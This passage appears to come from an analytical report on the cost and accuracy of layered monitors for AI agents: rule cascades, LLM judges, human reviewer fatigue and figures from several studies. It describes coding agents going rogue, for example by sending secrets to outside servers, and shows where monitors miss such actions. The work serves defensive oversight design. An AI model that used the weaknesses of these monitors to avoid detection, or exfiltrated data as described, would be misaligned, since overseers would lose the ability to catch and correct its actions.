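The first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade cost a third as much as the next stage, so it had to settle more than a third of cases to save money. It settled about 90%. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) derive this break-even rule in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* for systems that choose which language model answers a question, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors. They warn that a stage can start losing money unnoticed if the share it settles gradually falls.

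With three or more stages, the rule can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, stages A, B and C cost 1, 2 and 100. A settles 10% of cases, B settles another 80%, and C settles the last 10%. A fails the test because it settles only 10% of cases but costs 50% as much as B. Yet with A, the average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100, or 12.8. Without A, C has to handle 20% of cases, and the average cost rises to 2 + 0.2 × 100, or 22.

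Removing A raises the cost because B has low confidence on exactly the cases that A settles, so they would go through B and on to C. Each case that A settles therefore saves 102, the combined cost of B and C. A settles 10% of cases, so it saves an average of 10.2 per case and costs 1. A weak stage can be worth keeping if it settles cases that the next stage can't, and a developer can find this out only by calculating the cost of the full cascade with and without it.

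The share of actions that the first stage settles can also grow. In the second *AgentTrust* report, Yang lets the judge write new rules from its verdicts on easily recognised threats. In simulated traffic, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%, which would cut the cost of running the judge by about 12%.

Some checks should never go to the cheap stage, whatever it costs to run them elsewhere. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a rule about disclosing conflicts of interest. Code can check in microseconds whether a disclosure went out within three days, so using a judge for that wastes one call each time. Deciding whether the conflict is serious enough to matter takes judgement. Code that only looks for a mention of a conflict will pass every disclosure that contains one, causing the same unnoticed miss in every agent that uses the check.

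### What free rules cost in StepShield

*StepShield* reports both prices and error rates for a cascade. Felicia and colleagues monitored coding agents one step at a time to see whether they "went rogue", for instance by sending secrets to an outside server. The first stage checks each step against 847 text patterns. It clears or flags 74.2% of steps and sends the other 25.8% to a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini. This cuts the cost from 30 cents per 1,000 steps to 7.7 cents. The cost is also easy to predict, because the judge received between 25% and 27% of steps as the share of rogue runs varied from 1% to 20%.

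A free stage saves money under the break-even rule if it settles anything. The error rates, from 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, are much less encouraging.

| Monitor | Rogue runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Judge alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Cascade of rules and judge | 75.9% | 44.4% |

Over 1,000 runs of average length, 81 of them rogue, as in the study's larger test set, the cascade saves about $2.80 compared with sending every step to the judge. But it misses 16 more rogue runs and wrongly flags about 357 more clean ones. At 65 cents each, reviewing those extra flags would cost about 80 times what the cascade saves, not counting any harm from the missed runs.

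The cascade does badly because it treats the rules' confident verdicts as final, and many of them are wrong. Even the rules' correct detections were often lucky. The rules raised the alarm within three steps of the first violation in only 23% of the rogue runs they caught, about the same as an alarm at a random step. The judge's figure was 89%. Most of the rules' other alarms came earlier, while the agent was still doing legitimate work.

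The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, though. Language models wrote all the runs, and the results were very different on another 1,278 runs built from the templates the team had used to develop the rules. On those runs, the judge wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean runs and the cascade 25.8%. A developer can estimate the savings from the escalation rate alone, but has to measure the errors on their own traffic.

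### Human review as a layer with limited capacity

A human reviewer differs from the other layers because the output of those layers affects how well the reviewer works. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), reviews get worse when the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs exceeds the time reviewers have. It cites evidence from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

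False alarms take up most of this time. In the million-action example, the rules raise 69,000 of them. Assuming each takes a minute to review, that is 1,150 hours of work. A company with a million actions a month would need about nine people, each reviewing for six hours a day. They would find one newly caught harmful action for about every 740 false alarms.

The break-even table assumes that these people stop every harmful action they see. If they stop only a share r, the return is r times as large, so the loss at which the layer pays for itself is 1/r times as high. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% overall, which would raise the $480 for the rules to about $3,600. Their late-session rate would raise it to about $9,700. Letting the monitor block actions itself looks much better, as long as a mistaken block only forces a retry.

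Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent is partly a way to save human attention. The fast first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, or 850 in 10,000. A second stage that reasons about those flags reduces the number to 40, but it raises the miss rate on real actions that went beyond the user's wishes from 6.6% to 17%. If people reviewed the first stage's flags instead, they would have to stop about 89% of the harmful actions they saw to match the 17% miss rate. Anthropic's testers, who had no such flag to warn them, stopped a much smaller share, even early in a session.

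Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about preference rather than danger, but asking people fewer, larger questions may be a better use of their attention.

Once a reviewer is tired, each further false alarm takes up time and also makes them more likely to miss a harmful action. Turan assumed that a tired reviewer's chance of catching a harmful action falls by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. At that rate, each extra false alarm before an action that would cause a $10,000 loss adds $200 to the expected loss. In the simulation, raising the reviewer's capacity from 25 cases to 50 cut the share of dangerous actions that got through at the best setting from 42% to 22%. Hiring a second reviewer might therefore achieve more than buying another monitor.

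*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends enforcing a maximum load per reviewer. If requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would let a developer measure r.

### Another layer or a better one

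A developer could instead spend the same money on improving the existing layer. The best argument for this is that a better layer can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas an added veto layer can never reduce false alarms. Felicia and colleagues reduced both by changing only the judge's prompt. On the 1,278 runs, they replaced a one-line question with a prompt that listed kinds of violation and gave examples. The share of rogue runs caught rose from 52% to 62%, and false alarms fell from 44.2% to 36.4%. The new prompt added 0.14 seconds per step.

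Replacing the model can achieve about as much as adding a layer. In Yang's data, Opus and the rules together missed seven dangerous actions, while GPT-5.5 alone missed eight. The figure for GPT-5.5 holds only if people stop every action it refers to them.

A higher price doesn't guarantee a better monitor, as three older models on the 216 *StepShield* test runs show.

| Judge | Rogue runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Cost per 1,000 steps |
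|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 5.6% | $0.30 |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | $0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | $15.00 |

Opus 4 cost 50 times as much and improved neither error rate. The choice between the other two depends on how much a missed rogue run costs. If one run in 1,000 is rogue and a false alarm costs 65 cents, o4-mini is better when a missed run costs less than about $390, and GPT-4.1-mini is better when it costs more. That threshold is very rough because it is based on a comparison of six false alarms with one.

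When better models stop reducing misses, money is better spent on a different kind of layer, especially if the developer can control its false alarms. In the second *AgentTrust* report, Yang added a judge to the rules but let it change their verdict only when it was confident. On one test set of 630 actions, the miss rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. An earlier version that always used the judge had raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. With no new false alarms, the only added cost, apart from delay, is computing. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the judge then pays for itself once a harmful action costs about $6. The confidence threshold has to suit each provider's model. The test also included only 188 harmless actions, so a small rise in false alarms could have gone unnoticed.

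A second layer also limits the damage when the first one changes. By Yang's counts, a company that relied on Sonnet alone could have let through 74 more of the 560 dangerous actions after moving from version 4.6 to version 5. With the rules also in place, one or two got past both layers with the older model and ten with the newer one.
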